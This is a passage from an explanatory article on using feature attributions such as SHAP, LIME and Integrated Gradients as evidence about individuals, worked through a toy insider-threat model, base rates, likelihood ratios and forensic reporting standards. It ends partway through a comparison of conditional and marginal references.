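# Using per-case feature attributions as evidence in high-stakes decisions about individuals

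## How one score is divided among its inputs

A predictive model learns from past cases to turn the inputs for a case into a score, such as a probability of fraud. The case may be a person, a payment or a login session. An attribution is a list of numbers that divides the score for one case among its inputs. Software usually draws these shares as a bar chart, which a human reviewer reads beside the score before deciding whether to block, investigate, treat or refuse.

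A security analyst might open a flagged session on an employee's account and see a score of 0.80 above three bars labelled "night login", "bulk download" and "new device". The analyst can lock the account, phone the employee or close the alert. Security teams see such charts on intrusion alerts, and payment companies, lenders and hospitals use them too. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) built a review screen modelled on professional fraud tools. It shows the score between 0 and 1, its percentile, a bar chart of the four inputs with the largest attributions, and short automatic sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality* includes a chart for one patient that separates the inputs that push the prediction towards death from those that push it towards survival.

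### Six orders and an average

A small model lets a reader do the whole calculation by hand. Suppose the model behind the flagged session has three inputs, each either 0 or 1: N for a login at night, D for a bulk download and V for a new device. Its score is

$$f = 0.05 + 0.10N + 0.15D + 0.40ND + 0.10V$$

The score is 0.05 for a session with none of the three features. The term 0.40ND is zero unless N and D are both 1, so a bulk download at night raises the score by far more than the two features do separately. The flagged session has all three features and scores 0.80.

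Dividing a score requires a reference to compare it with (also called a baseline or background). Here the reference is an account with none of the three signs, which scores 0.05. The amount to divide is therefore 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75.

The obvious procedure is to start at the reference, switch the inputs to the values of the case one at a time, and write down how much the score rises at each step. But the result depends on the order. If N goes first, the score rises from 0.05 to 0.15, and N gets 0.10. If D has already gone, switching N takes the score from 0.20 to 0.70, and N gets 0.50. Nothing about the session makes one order more correct than another, so the Shapley method averages over all of them. Three inputs have six orders:

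| Order of switching | N adds | D adds | V adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, D, V | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| N, V, D | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| D, N, V | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| D, V, N | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| V, N, D | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| V, D, N | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.30** | **0.35** | **0.10** |

The averages add up to 0.75. V adds the same amount in every row because no term of the model combines it with another input. The amounts for N and D depend on their order, because the 0.40 that requires both is credited to whichever of the two comes later.

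### The Shapley formula and its axioms

The average has a closed form, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way of dividing the joint winnings of a group of players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution of input $i$, its Shapley value. $F$ is the set of all inputs and $d$ is their number, three in the example. $S$ is a group of inputs that excludes $i$, and $|S|$ is its size. $v(S)$ is the score when the inputs in $S$ have the values of the case and all the others have the values of the reference. If the reference is a population, $v(S)$ is an average over that population. The bracket is the change in the score when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$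 ways to arrange the inputs before $i$, $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, and $d!$ orders in total.

The sum for N has four terms, one for each set of inputs to which N can be added: the empty set (weight 1/3, change 0.10), D alone (1/6, 0.50), V alone (1/6, 0.10), and D and V together (1/3, 0.50). The result is 0.30, as in the table.

Shapley did not simply propose the average. He proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out in the notation of machine learning:

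- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the score minus the reference score.
- **Symmetry.** Two inputs that always make the same difference get the same attribution.
- **Zero for unused inputs.** An input that never changes the score gets 0.
- **Linearity.** If a score is the sum of two parts, the attribution of the whole is the sum of the attributions of the parts.

The running example shows why these conditions allow only one division. By linearity, each term of the model can be divided separately. The term 0.10N depends only on N, so N gets all of it, and the same applies to the terms that contain only D or only V. V plays no part in the remaining term, 0.40ND, and gets 0 from it. N and D are interchangeable in that term, so they split it equally and get 0.20 each. N's total is therefore 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, and D's is 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35. Shapley's general proof works the same way,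 because any $v$ can be written as a sum of terms that each contribute their full amount when all their inputs are present and nothing otherwise.

Some axioms matter more to a reviewer than others. Completeness gives the bars a unit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says it "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". Symmetry, a rule of fair division, assigns half of the 0.40 to the night login. Nothing in the model determines which of the two inputs deserves the larger share of an effect that needs both.

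### Why Lundberg and Lee built SHAP on this

By 2017 researchers had many attribution methods and little basis for choosing among them. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) noticed that six of these methods explain a score as a starting value plus one number for each input. They then asked which methods of this form have three properties. Local accuracy is another name for completeness. Missingness means that an input absent from the case gets an attribution of 0. Consistency means that if the model changes so that an input's contribution grows or stays the same, whatever the other inputs are, the input's attribution must not fall. In the running example, raising the coefficient of D from 0.15 to 0.25 raises D's attribution from 0.35 to 0.45.

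Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have all three properties. A method of this form that gives other numbers must violate local accuracy or consistency, and they took this as a strong reason for everyone to use Shapley values. They called their version SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, and released software with it. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) extended the argument to models built from decision trees, where the only earlier method for single cases violated consistency.

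Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit the way SHAP does. They told 30 people about a sickness score that is 5 with only a fever or only a cough and 2 with both, and told another 52 about three men whose profit depended on the best result any of them achieved. Participants divided the credit among the symptoms or the men, and their most common answers agreed with SHAP much better than with the other methods tested. This is decent evidence that people find the Shapley division natural in a small puzzle whose rules they know, but a reviewer has to make a decision about someone using a model too large to understand that way.

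The theorem picks out one attribution only after someone has fixed $v$ by deciding what it means for an input to be "switched off". Sarpong and Commey stress that the axioms leave this choice open, and they conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Changing the reference changes the bars for the same session, and every axiom still holds.

Exact Shapley values can take a lot of computation, because the formula needs a score for every possible group of inputs. Three inputs make 8 groups, and the 54 inputs in the fraud data of Oliveira e Silva and colleagues make about 18 quadrillion. Most SHAP charts therefore rely on a shortcut. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to get exact values quickly. KernelSHAP works with any model by scoring a sample of groups and recovering the Shapley values from a weighted regression. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust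 or not to trust an explanation*, point out that the standard software caps the number of groups by default, so a case with more than 11 inputs gets an estimate from random samples. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the Shapley values directly, because a payment system has only milliseconds to respond. The chart shows exact values and estimates as the same kind of bar, without indicating which method produced them.

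### LIME and Integrated Gradients

LIME, published a year before SHAP, explains a score by approximating the model near the case. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) create many copies of the case with some components switched off at random and run the model on each copy. They then fit a simple linear formula to the resulting scores, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attribution, usually limited to a handful of inputs. In their illustration, a model predicts flu, LIME lists sneezing and headache as reasons for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as a reason against it, and a doctor weighs the list against medical knowledge. They warned that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no linear formula that describes it, and suggested estimating the quality of the fit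 and showing it to the user.

Integrated Gradients suits neural networks and other models whose score changes smoothly with the inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, draw a straight line from the reference $x'$ to the case $x$. At each point on the line they take the gradient for input $i$, which is the rate at which the score changes when that input alone moves a little. The attribution is the average gradient along the line times the distance the input travels:

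$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the case. The method satisfies completeness, and in practice 20 to 300 evaluations are enough, so it can be used on images with thousands of pixels.

On the flagged session, Integrated Gradients happens to agree with the Shapley values. The gradient for N is 0.10 + 0.40D, which averages 0.30 as D rises from 0 to 1 along the line. (The calculation includes sessions with half a bulk download, which do not exist.) The two methods disagree in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, where the score equals the smaller of two inputs, the reference is 0 and 0, and the case is 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole score to the input with value 1, because it limits the score, while the Shapley method gives each input half.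 The researchers call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Integrated Gradients also has a uniqueness theorem, within the family of methods that follow a single path from reference to case. So two methods can each be the only one to satisfy a sensible list of axioms and still disagree about a model with two inputs.

LIME's coefficients for the session depend on how wide a neighbourhood the developer sets. If all eight combinations of N, D and V count equally, the coefficients are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.10. These match the Shapley values, although the fitted formula gives the session 0.70 instead of 0.80. If the neighbourhood is so narrow that only the session and the three copies with one input switched off count, the coefficients are 0.50 for N, 0.55 for D and 0.10 for V. They add up to 1.15 because the full 0.40 is now included in both N and D. Both sets are arithmetically correct.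 Amparore and colleagues attribute the difference between LIME and SHAP to what "important" means in each method. In LIME, an input is important if small variations around the case change the score, while in SHAP it is important if the distance from the reference does. They consider the two kinds of explanation not directly comparable. A reviewer who sees a bar chart without the name of the method cannot tell which meaning applies.

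### Reading a waterfall or force plot

The *waterfall plot*, one of the SHAP software's two common charts for a single case, reads from the bottom up. It starts at the average score over the reference data. Each row moves the running total right with a red bar or left with a blue one, and the top row ends at the case's score. The largest bars are at the top, and grey text beside each input's name gives its value. For the flagged session, the plot starts at 0.05. The new device raises the total to 0.15, the night login to 0.45 and the bulk download to 0.80, all with red bars.

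The intermediate values are running totals, not model scores. The model scores a night login from a new device without a download at 0.25, not at the running total of 0.45.

A force plot lays the same bars end to end on a single line, with red bars on the left and blue bars on the right, meeting at the score. On both charts, a red bar means that the input raised this score relative to the reference, and a blue bar means that the input lowered it. An older version of the SHAP documentation describes each bar as the impact of the "evidence" an input provides. A fraud investigator or a caseworker should read that word narrowly, as referring to what moved the model's score.

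Before comparing lengths, a reader should check the units. Many models produce probabilities by way of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability. A probability of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, and 0.80 has log-odds of 1.39. For classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular package for tree models, SHAP explains the log-odds by default. The choice changes more than the labels on the axis. Here is the flagged session in both units, with the same model and the same reference:

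| | Probability | Share of the total | Log-odds | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (reference) | 0.05 | | −2.94 | |
| Night login (N) | 0.30 | 40% | 1.63 | 38% |
| Bulk download (D) | 0.35 | 47% | 1.93 | 44% |
| New device (V) | 0.10 | 13% | 0.78 | 18% |
| End (score) | 0.80 | | 1.39 | |

The new device's share grows by more than a third, though nothing about the session has changed. The SHAP force plot also has a setting that labels the axis with probabilities but leaves the bars in log-odds, so bars of the same length represent different changes in probability. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a score from 0.05 to about 0.13, or from 0.50 to about 0.73.

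Attribution displays tend to merge small inputs, leave them unlabeled or omit them. The waterfall plot shows ten rows by default and merges the smallest inputs into one of them, so its bars still add up. The force plot doesn't label inputs below 5% of the total bar length. A screen that shows only the four largest of 54 bars, like the one in the fraud study, loses completeness, so a reviewer cannot tell from the bars how much of the score the other 50 inputs account for.

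### What the colours and lengths leave out

The bars in a waterfall plot show no margin of error. SHAP's guide to the plot describes a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the prediction. The guide calls this odd and says that explaining it would take a closer look at the data and should include retraining the model on random resamples of the data to measure the uncertainty. The bar for capital gain would look the same whether retraining left it unchanged or reversed its direction.

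The chart shows the reference only as a number. A start of 0.05 could be the score of one quiet account, the average over all employees or the average over last month's alerts, and the bars depend on which it is. Sometimes the number is a software default. *Force plots*, a documentation page from the data company Snowflake, describes a charting function that starts at 0.0 unless the developer sets another value, although the documentation advises using the model's average prediction. With a start of 0.0, the three bars of the flagged session would end at 0.75 instead of at the model's score of 0.80.

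The chart has no bar for the interaction between N and D. The model adds 0.10 for a night login, 0.15 for a bulk download and a further 0.40 when both occur. The chart splits that 0.40 equally, showing 0.30 for the night login and 0.35 for the download. Sarpong and Commey describe extensions of the Shapley value that give pairs of inputs their own entry. One of them, the Shapley-Taylor index, would list the 0.40 separately, but the standard plots do not use it. As a result, a second model with no interaction, whose score is 0.05 + 0.30N + 0.35D + 0.10V, produces exactly the same chart for this session. However, the two models can give other people very different scores. An employee who logs in at night from a known device and downloads nothing scores 0.15 under the original model and 0.35 under the second, so an analyst who has learned from the chart that night logins are "worth 0.30" would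 be right only about the second model.

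## Deciding what the attribution has to prove

The analyst who has read the chart for the flagged session must now write something in the case file. The same three bars could stand behind four different statements, and each statement needs its own evidence:

| Statement in the file | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The score is 0.75 above the reference score, and these inputs account for the difference. | The attribution, with its method, reference and units |
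| The score would have been lower without the night login. | A what-if query, which means changing the input and running the model again |
| The score is right for this session. | Outcomes of past sessions with similar scores, a check that the inputs are correct, and facts the model did not have |
| The employee stole data. | Evidence about the employee, weighed against innocent explanations and the rarity of theft |

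A session's score can be correct even if the employee is innocent. If the scores are well calibrated, 80 of every 100 sessions that score 0.80 are malicious and 20 are harmless. The score cannot show which group this session belongs to.

### The score and what would change it

The attribution is itself the evidence for the difference between the case's score and the reference score. Anyone with access to the model can check it by scoring both and confirming that the feature attributions add up to the difference. Exact Shapley values add up this way however bad the model is, even if it was trained on random labels.

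The length of a feature's bar does not show how much the score would change without that feature. Removing the night login lowers the session's score by 0.50, from 0.80 to 0.30, but its bar is only 0.30 long. The download shows a similar gap, and only the new device's bar matches the fall in score. A what-if query shows the change directly and takes one run of the model. But a lower score is not evidence of honesty, since an employee could get one just by copying files during the day.

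A reviewer may also want to use this chart to draw conclusions about other people's sessions. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked when that is possible. They start with all the models that would give this case this score, and call an explanation informative if it narrows down how those models could classify other cases. They proved that SHAP values are uninformative in this sense if the model could be a decision tree of any size. This holds for any finite number of explanations, so reading more charts does not help. SHAP values become informative if the trees are shallow, with only a few splits between the top of a tree and a prediction.

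This is a worst-case result about what a chart can guarantee. A particular trained model may behave quite regularly, but the reviewer needs evidence beyond the chart to show that, such as the developer's limit on tree depth or a batch of what-if queries.

### Whether the score is right

To judge whether a score is right, a reviewer has to check it against something. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, illustrate this with a maze. A program reports that a path leads from the entrance to the exit and draws it. A person can check the drawn path in seconds, even if finding it would have taken much longer. A reviewer can't check a fraud score this way from a bar chart beside it, because the chart only describes how the model reached the score. Fok and Weld argue that this kind of explanation seldom lets anyone verify the answer.

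*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied SHAP to a content moderation model that flags toxic comments. SHAP highlighted insults in comments the model had correctly flagged, and single swear words or bits of political jargon in some harmless comments it had wrongly flagged. The highlighted words look like plausible triggers in both cases, so a moderator has to read the whole comment to tell whether the flag is correct.

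### Why an attribution adds no information about the person

Software computes an attribution entirely from the model, the case and the reference. The attribution therefore provides no further evidence that the employee stole data to someone who already has all three and can make full use of them.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this into a proof. Let $s$ be the truth about the employee, $x$ the inputs, $\hat{y}$ the score and $z$ the attribution. With the model and the reference fixed, $x$ and $\hat{y}$ completely determine $z$. Learning $z$ after $x$ and $\hat{y}$ therefore cannot change the probability of $s$:

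$$P(s \mid x, \hat{y}, z) = P(s \mid x, \hat{y})$$

An ideal reviewer, who knows how inputs, scores and outcomes are related, would make the same decision with or without the chart, however serious a wrong decision would be. Guo and colleagues add that if this reviewer has all the model's inputs, even the score is redundant. The random sampling in KernelSHAP doesn't affect the argument, because sampling noise is unrelated to the employee.

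The proof implies that a case file entry cites one source twice when it lists a high score and then a SHAP chart "confirming" it.

No real reviewer meets the conditions of the proof, which is the defenders' best reply. Guo and colleagues themselves point out that offering people explanations presupposes that they fall short of the ideal. An analyst with 54 inputs and two minutes cannot take in all of them, and a few bars may take less effort to use. An analyst with sound knowledge but little time can also check the longest bars against that knowledge to judge whether to trust the score. Someone who knows nothing about either the field or the model's record gains nothing, because they have nothing to compare the bars with.

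An attribution can also lead the analyst to a fact outside the model. Suppose the bar for the new device prompts the analyst to check the equipment register, which shows that the company issued the laptop yesterday. The register is new evidence about the employee, and the chart helped by leading the analyst to it. Guo and colleagues argue, against Fok and Weld, that a signal can reveal little about the truth and still be useful if it steers people towards information that only those people have.

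Guo and colleagues calculated how much an ideal decision maker would gain from seeing explanations instead of the case file in a medical task, where a model predicted heart trouble from chest X-rays. LIME and SHAP helped less than examples of similar patients, and every explanation helped far less than the full information about the patient.

The defenders also hope that a chart will expose an absurd reason for a score. Fok and Weld accept that, in the best case, such an explanation lets the reviewer see that the model relied on something it should not have and disregard the score. But they warn that people often find it easier to explain the absurd reason away, and most experiments they surveyed found little benefit from explanations.

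An input that seems irrelevant can also be a good reason for a score. Suppose a security log records all logins in head-office time. An employee's home time zone has no connection with theft, but a good model needs it to work out whether a login happened at night where the employee lives. The time zone therefore appears in the attribution chart, and an analyst who finds it absurd may dismiss a sound score. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. It has no association with the outcome but helps the model correct another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) summarizes findings that popular attribution methods systematically give suppressors non-zero importance. For Shapley values, this depends on what the value function $v$ measures. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) examines three choices of $v$ for a model with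 two inputs, and the suppressor gets exactly zero when $v$ is R², a measure of how well a group of inputs predicts the outcome. But R² describes a whole data set, so this choice cannot produce a chart for one case.

In image models, a suspicious-looking highlight may not reflect anything the model learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained three groups of models to tell cats from dogs. For the first group, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, which made it a usable clue. For the second, they put it on half of each, which made it useless, and the third group saw no watermarks in training. The first group relied on the watermark. When it stopped being informative, their score on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.92 to 0.79. But all five attribution methods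 highlighted the watermark in all three groups. Its presence in the test picture explained over 45% of the variation in how much importance its area received, while its usefulness in training explained at most 3%. A highlighted watermark was therefore poor evidence that a model had learned to rely on it. This weakens the claim that attributions reliably expose bad reasons, although the study does not show that bar charts for a handful of named inputs have the same fault.

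### The rarity of the event

Whatever the chart shows, the probability that a flagged employee did something wrong depends heavily on how rare wrongdoing is. Suppose that 1 session in 1,000 is malicious, and that the alert catches 90% of malicious sessions and flags 1% of innocent ones. Of 100,000 sessions, 100 are malicious, and the alert flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 innocent sessions. The probability that a flagged session is malicious is therefore

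$$\frac{90}{90 + 999} \approx 8.3\%$$

Many people expect a much higher figure, because they notice the low false-alarm rate and forget how many innocent sessions it applies to. This is the base-rate fallacy, which Stefan Axelsson described for intrusion detection in 2000. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions reaching 1 in 1,000. Even at 1 in 1,000, the probability in this example would be 47%.

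*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes the problem in a detector for malicious commands. The detector produced far more false positives than expected, and the paper traces the excess to the base rate. It favors having analysts sift through the extra alerts over using stricter settings, which might miss real attacks. That policy is sensible as long as everyone treats an alert as a reason to investigate.

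A convincing chart does not change the 8.3% chance that a flagged session is malicious. Each of the 1,089 flagged sessions has a high score and a chart to match, so the charts for the 999 innocent employees also have long red bars. A chart could change that chance only if some pattern of bars were more common among the 90 malicious sessions than among the other 999. A security team can look for such a pattern in its closed cases, but the pattern would come from the inputs, which the team could count without any chart.

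A score of 0.80 does not necessarily mean an 80% probability that the session is malicious. If the developer trained the model on equal numbers of malicious and innocent sessions, its scores will be much too high for real traffic unless someone rescales them.

### Two red flags with one cause

The alert flags 90% of malicious sessions and 1% of innocent ones, so it is 90 times as likely to go off if a session is malicious. This number is its likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule uses it to update the odds:

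$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{odds before the evidence}$$

The odds of a malicious session are 1 to 999 before the alert and 90 to 999 after it, which again gives 8.3%.

Now leave the alert aside and take two red flags, a night login and a new device, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. An analyst who treats them as independent multiplies the ratios to get 100, which raises the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 9.1%. But a single business trip can cause both, because the employee is working in another time zone on a travel laptop. These frequencies include such trips:

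| | Night login | New device | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Innocent sessions | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 10 | 12 |

If the two flags were independent among innocent sessions, only 0.25% of those sessions would have both, but business trips make the combination ten times as common, at 2.5%. The correct ratio for the two flags together is therefore 12, which gives a probability of 1.2%. Once the analyst knows about the night login, the new device multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

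A bar chart makes it easy for a reviewer to count two signs of one trip as separate confirmations, because each sign gets its own bar. The score itself may be fine, since a model trained on many business trips can learn how often the two signs occur together. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe the extreme case, a credit file with two duplicate indicators of the same missed payment. Once a lender knows one indicator, the other adds nothing, yet a Shapley division of the evidence assigns half of it to each.

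An expert witness multiplied probabilities this way in 1999, when an English court tried Sally Clark for the murder of her two infant sons. The witness multiplied the probability of one cot death by itself, which is valid only if a first death in a family makes a second no more likely. The Royal Statistical Society's *Statistics and the Law* recounts that the Society wrote to the Lord Chancellor about the miscalculation.

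### What forensic scientists do instead

Forensic scientists have to weigh fibres, glass and DNA for people who were not in the laboratory, and they have written rules for doing so. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) bases its *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015) on the likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{findings} \mid \text{first proposition, background information})}{P(\text{findings} \mid \text{alternative, background information})}$$

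A scientist must state an alternative proposition or, if they cannot formulate one, say that the report does not assess the value of the findings. In the flagged session, the two propositions might be that the employee was stealing files and that the employee was working on a business trip. A SHAP chart compares the session with a reference that may be unrelated to either proposition.

ENFSI also gives a sample scale for putting ratios into words. A ratio between 2 and 10 is "weak support", one between 10 and 100 is "moderate support", and "strong support" starts at 1,000. The alert's ratio of 90 would count as moderate support for a malicious session, although the session is still probably innocent. Both can be true because the scale rates the findings and leaves out the base rate. Treating the ratio as the odds that the session is malicious is the transposed conditional, or prosecutor's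 fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic Science Activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, suggests wording for expert reports to warn readers against this error.

Both documents distinguish evaluation from a looser kind of opinion. ENFSI uses the word "explanation" only for accounts that someone thinks of after seeing the findings, such as that the defendant's shoe could have made the mark. These explanations may be obvious, speculative or fanciful. The Regulator calls this kind of work investigative. It can suggest what to look for next, but it does not indicate how strongly the findings support a conclusion. An attribution is investigative in this sense, so it can justify phoning the employee, whose answer may be worth evaluating.

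The Regulator also asks experts to make clear which level of issue they are addressing. In a security case, the source level would be whether the login came from the employee's laptop, the activity level whether the employee copied the files, and the offence level whether the copying was a crime. Strong evidence that the login came from the laptop doesn't establish who was using it. The bars aren't direct evidence at any of these levels, because they show how a model's score is divided among its features.

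Some forensic habits would work well at a review desk. ENFSI recommends that scientists write down what they would expect to find under each proposition before they examine anything, so that the findings do not influence those expectations. Before opening the chart, an analyst could likewise write down what a session on a business trip would look like. The Regulator matches the precision of a ratio to the data behind it. With a good data set, an expert gives one or two significant figures; with limited data, an order of magnitude; and with only experience, a verbal assessment. By contrast, a SHAP chart prints the same number of decimals in every case.

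### Why a SHAP value is not a likelihood ratio

When the chart is in log-odds, an analyst could easily mistake an attribution for a likelihood ratio. Adding to log-odds multiplies the odds, so the night login's bar of 1.63 multiplies the model's odds by about 5. This factor is not a likelihood ratio, because a likelihood ratio depends on how often night logins occur in malicious and in innocent sessions, and the SHAP calculation doesn't measure those frequencies.

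Sudjianto and Burakov set out three conditions under which Shapley values divide up the logarithm of a true likelihood ratio. The model's probabilities must be correct. When the calculation "switches off" an input, it must average over the values that input takes in real cases that match on the inputs still switched on. And it must average probabilities, then convert the result to log-odds. This last condition can matter a lot. Suppose half the matching cases have log-odds of 0 and half have 4, which are probabilities of 50% and 98%. The average log-odds are 2, or a probability of 88%. The average probability is 74%, or log-odds of only 1.05. SHAP charts in log-odds normally average the log-odds.

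Simple models come closer. In logistic regression, the log-odds of the prediction minus the log-odds of the base rate is the log likelihood ratio for all the inputs together. But *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) points out that separate ratios for the inputs are harder to get, because the model doesn't include the inputs' probabilities given the outcome. For a naive Bayes classifier with two outcomes, *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows that, with a suitable reference, each input's Shapley value differs from its contribution to the log-odds only by a shift that is the same for everyone. However, naive Bayes assumes that the inputs are independent once the outcome is known, and the business trip breaks that assumption.

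Even when all of Sudjianto and Burakov's conditions hold, a Shapley value may not be the number the reviewer wants. In the example of the two red flags, the night login has a ratio of 10 on its own but adds a factor of only 1.2 after the new device. The Shapley value averages over the two orders and would give each flag a factor of about 3.5, the square root of 12. The analyst cannot tell from that average how much either flag adds to what the file already contains.

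## Choosing what the case is compared with

The chart of the flagged session compares it with a quiet account that has none of the three signs. But suppose the employee works the night shift. A colleague on that shift logs in at night from a known device and downloads nothing, and the model scores the colleague's account at 0.15. With this account as the reference, the night login gets 0, because it is the same in both and switching it changes nothing. The download gets 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55, since the night login is already in place in every order. The new device still gets 0.10.

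| | Quiet account | Night-shift account | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (reference) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Night login (N) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Bulk download (D) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| New device (V) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| End (score) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first two charts are correct, and the bars in each sum correctly. Yet an analyst could take the first to show an employee who came in at an odd hour to copy files, and the second to show a night worker who did nothing unusual until the download. The staff rota would show which comparison fits this employee, but the model has no access to it.

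The last column is the chart for a reference population with equal numbers of both accounts. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, proved that a chart against a population is the average of the charts against its members, as long as the replacement values don't depend on the case. This average can hide large attributions that have opposite signs. In their model of hourly bike rentals, the hour of the day had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the comparisons with a single member. But its positive and negative values mostly cancelled out, so its average attribution was only 3 rentals, compared with 47 for temperature.

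### What "without this input" can mean

A model needs a value in every field, so software cannot simply leave an input out. It fills the field with other values and averages the resulting scores:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $\bar S$ is the group of inputs outside $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ are their replacement values. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues list seven types of reference, which differ in where the replacement values come from.

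A hiring example from Merrick and Taly shows how much the type matters. A moving company's model gives an applicant a score of 1 if he is a man and a good lifter, and 0 otherwise. Of the company's applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. No woman who lifts well has applied. These are the attributions for a man who lifts well:

| Reference | Where replacement values come from | Distribution | Male | Good lifter |
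|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One chosen case, here a woman who does not lift well | $X_{\bar S} = x'_{\bar S}$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uniform | Any possible value, all equally likely | $u(X_{\bar S})$ | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Marginal | One random applicant, who supplies all the missing values | $p(X_{\bar S})$ | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Joint-marginal | A different random applicant for each missing value | $\prod_{j \in \bar S} p(X_j)$ | 0.075 | 0.475 |
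| Conditional | Applicants who match the case on the inputs still switched on | $p(X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S)$ | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Filtered conditional | Applicants with scores in a chosen range, here those who scored 0 | $p(X_{\bar S} \mid f(X) \in \mathcal{Y})$ | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Search counterfactual | An altered copy of the case that gets the other outcome | $p(X^{(c)}_{\bar S} \mid f(X^{(c)}) \approx y^*)$ | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 |

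Merrick and Taly calculated the uniform, marginal, joint-marginal and conditional rows, and the other three follow from the same formula. In the last row, $X^{(c)}$ is the altered copy and $y^*$ is the outcome it should reach. Changing either input is enough to turn this applicant's 1 into a 0, so all the credit goes to whichever input the search happens to change.

The model treats its two inputs alike, but under the marginal reference lifting receives nine times as much attribution as sex. Since 90% of applicants are men, replacing "male" with a random applicant's value rarely changes anything. Merrick and Taly regard this as an artifact of the data. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the same behaviour in a similar example, arguing that a value far from its average does more to make a score unusual. On either view, someone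 checking this model for sex discrimination would see an attribution of 0.05 for sex, even though the model rejects every woman.

A fixed reference is the easiest to understand, but the attributions it produces can depend on how the data happen to be coded. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a linear model that uses height, weight and sex, with zero as the reference for every input. For the same man, sex gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, although the model's scores are identical. Using the average of each input as the reference removes this problem, but the reference is then a person who is half female and half male.

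Uniform references have no such coding problem, but they give rare values the same weight as common ones. Merrick and Taly explained an income prediction for a person with no capital gains. With a uniform reference, capital gains received an attribution of −0.79 and the other features received almost none. More than 90% of the people in the data have no capital gains either, but a uniform draw nearly always produces some.

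Most SHAP charts now use the marginal reference. KernelSHAP draws its replacement values this way, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP do so by default. TreeSHAP also has an older "path-dependent" mode, which approximates the conditional reference from the structure of the trees. A team that upgrades its software may therefore get different bars for an old case even if the model hasn't changed.

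### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued mostly about the marginal and conditional references, which agree only if the inputs are independent. An example from Janzing and colleagues, with names added here, shows what is at stake. A company's log has two inputs: $x_1$ records a night login, and $x_2$ records that the employee belongs to the night shift. Half the staff work nights, and they always log in at night, while nobody else does. The two inputs are therefore always equal. The model reads only the first, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. For a session in which both are 1, the values of $v$ are:

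| Inputs switched on | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Night login only | 1 | 1 |
| Night shift only | 1 | 0.5 |
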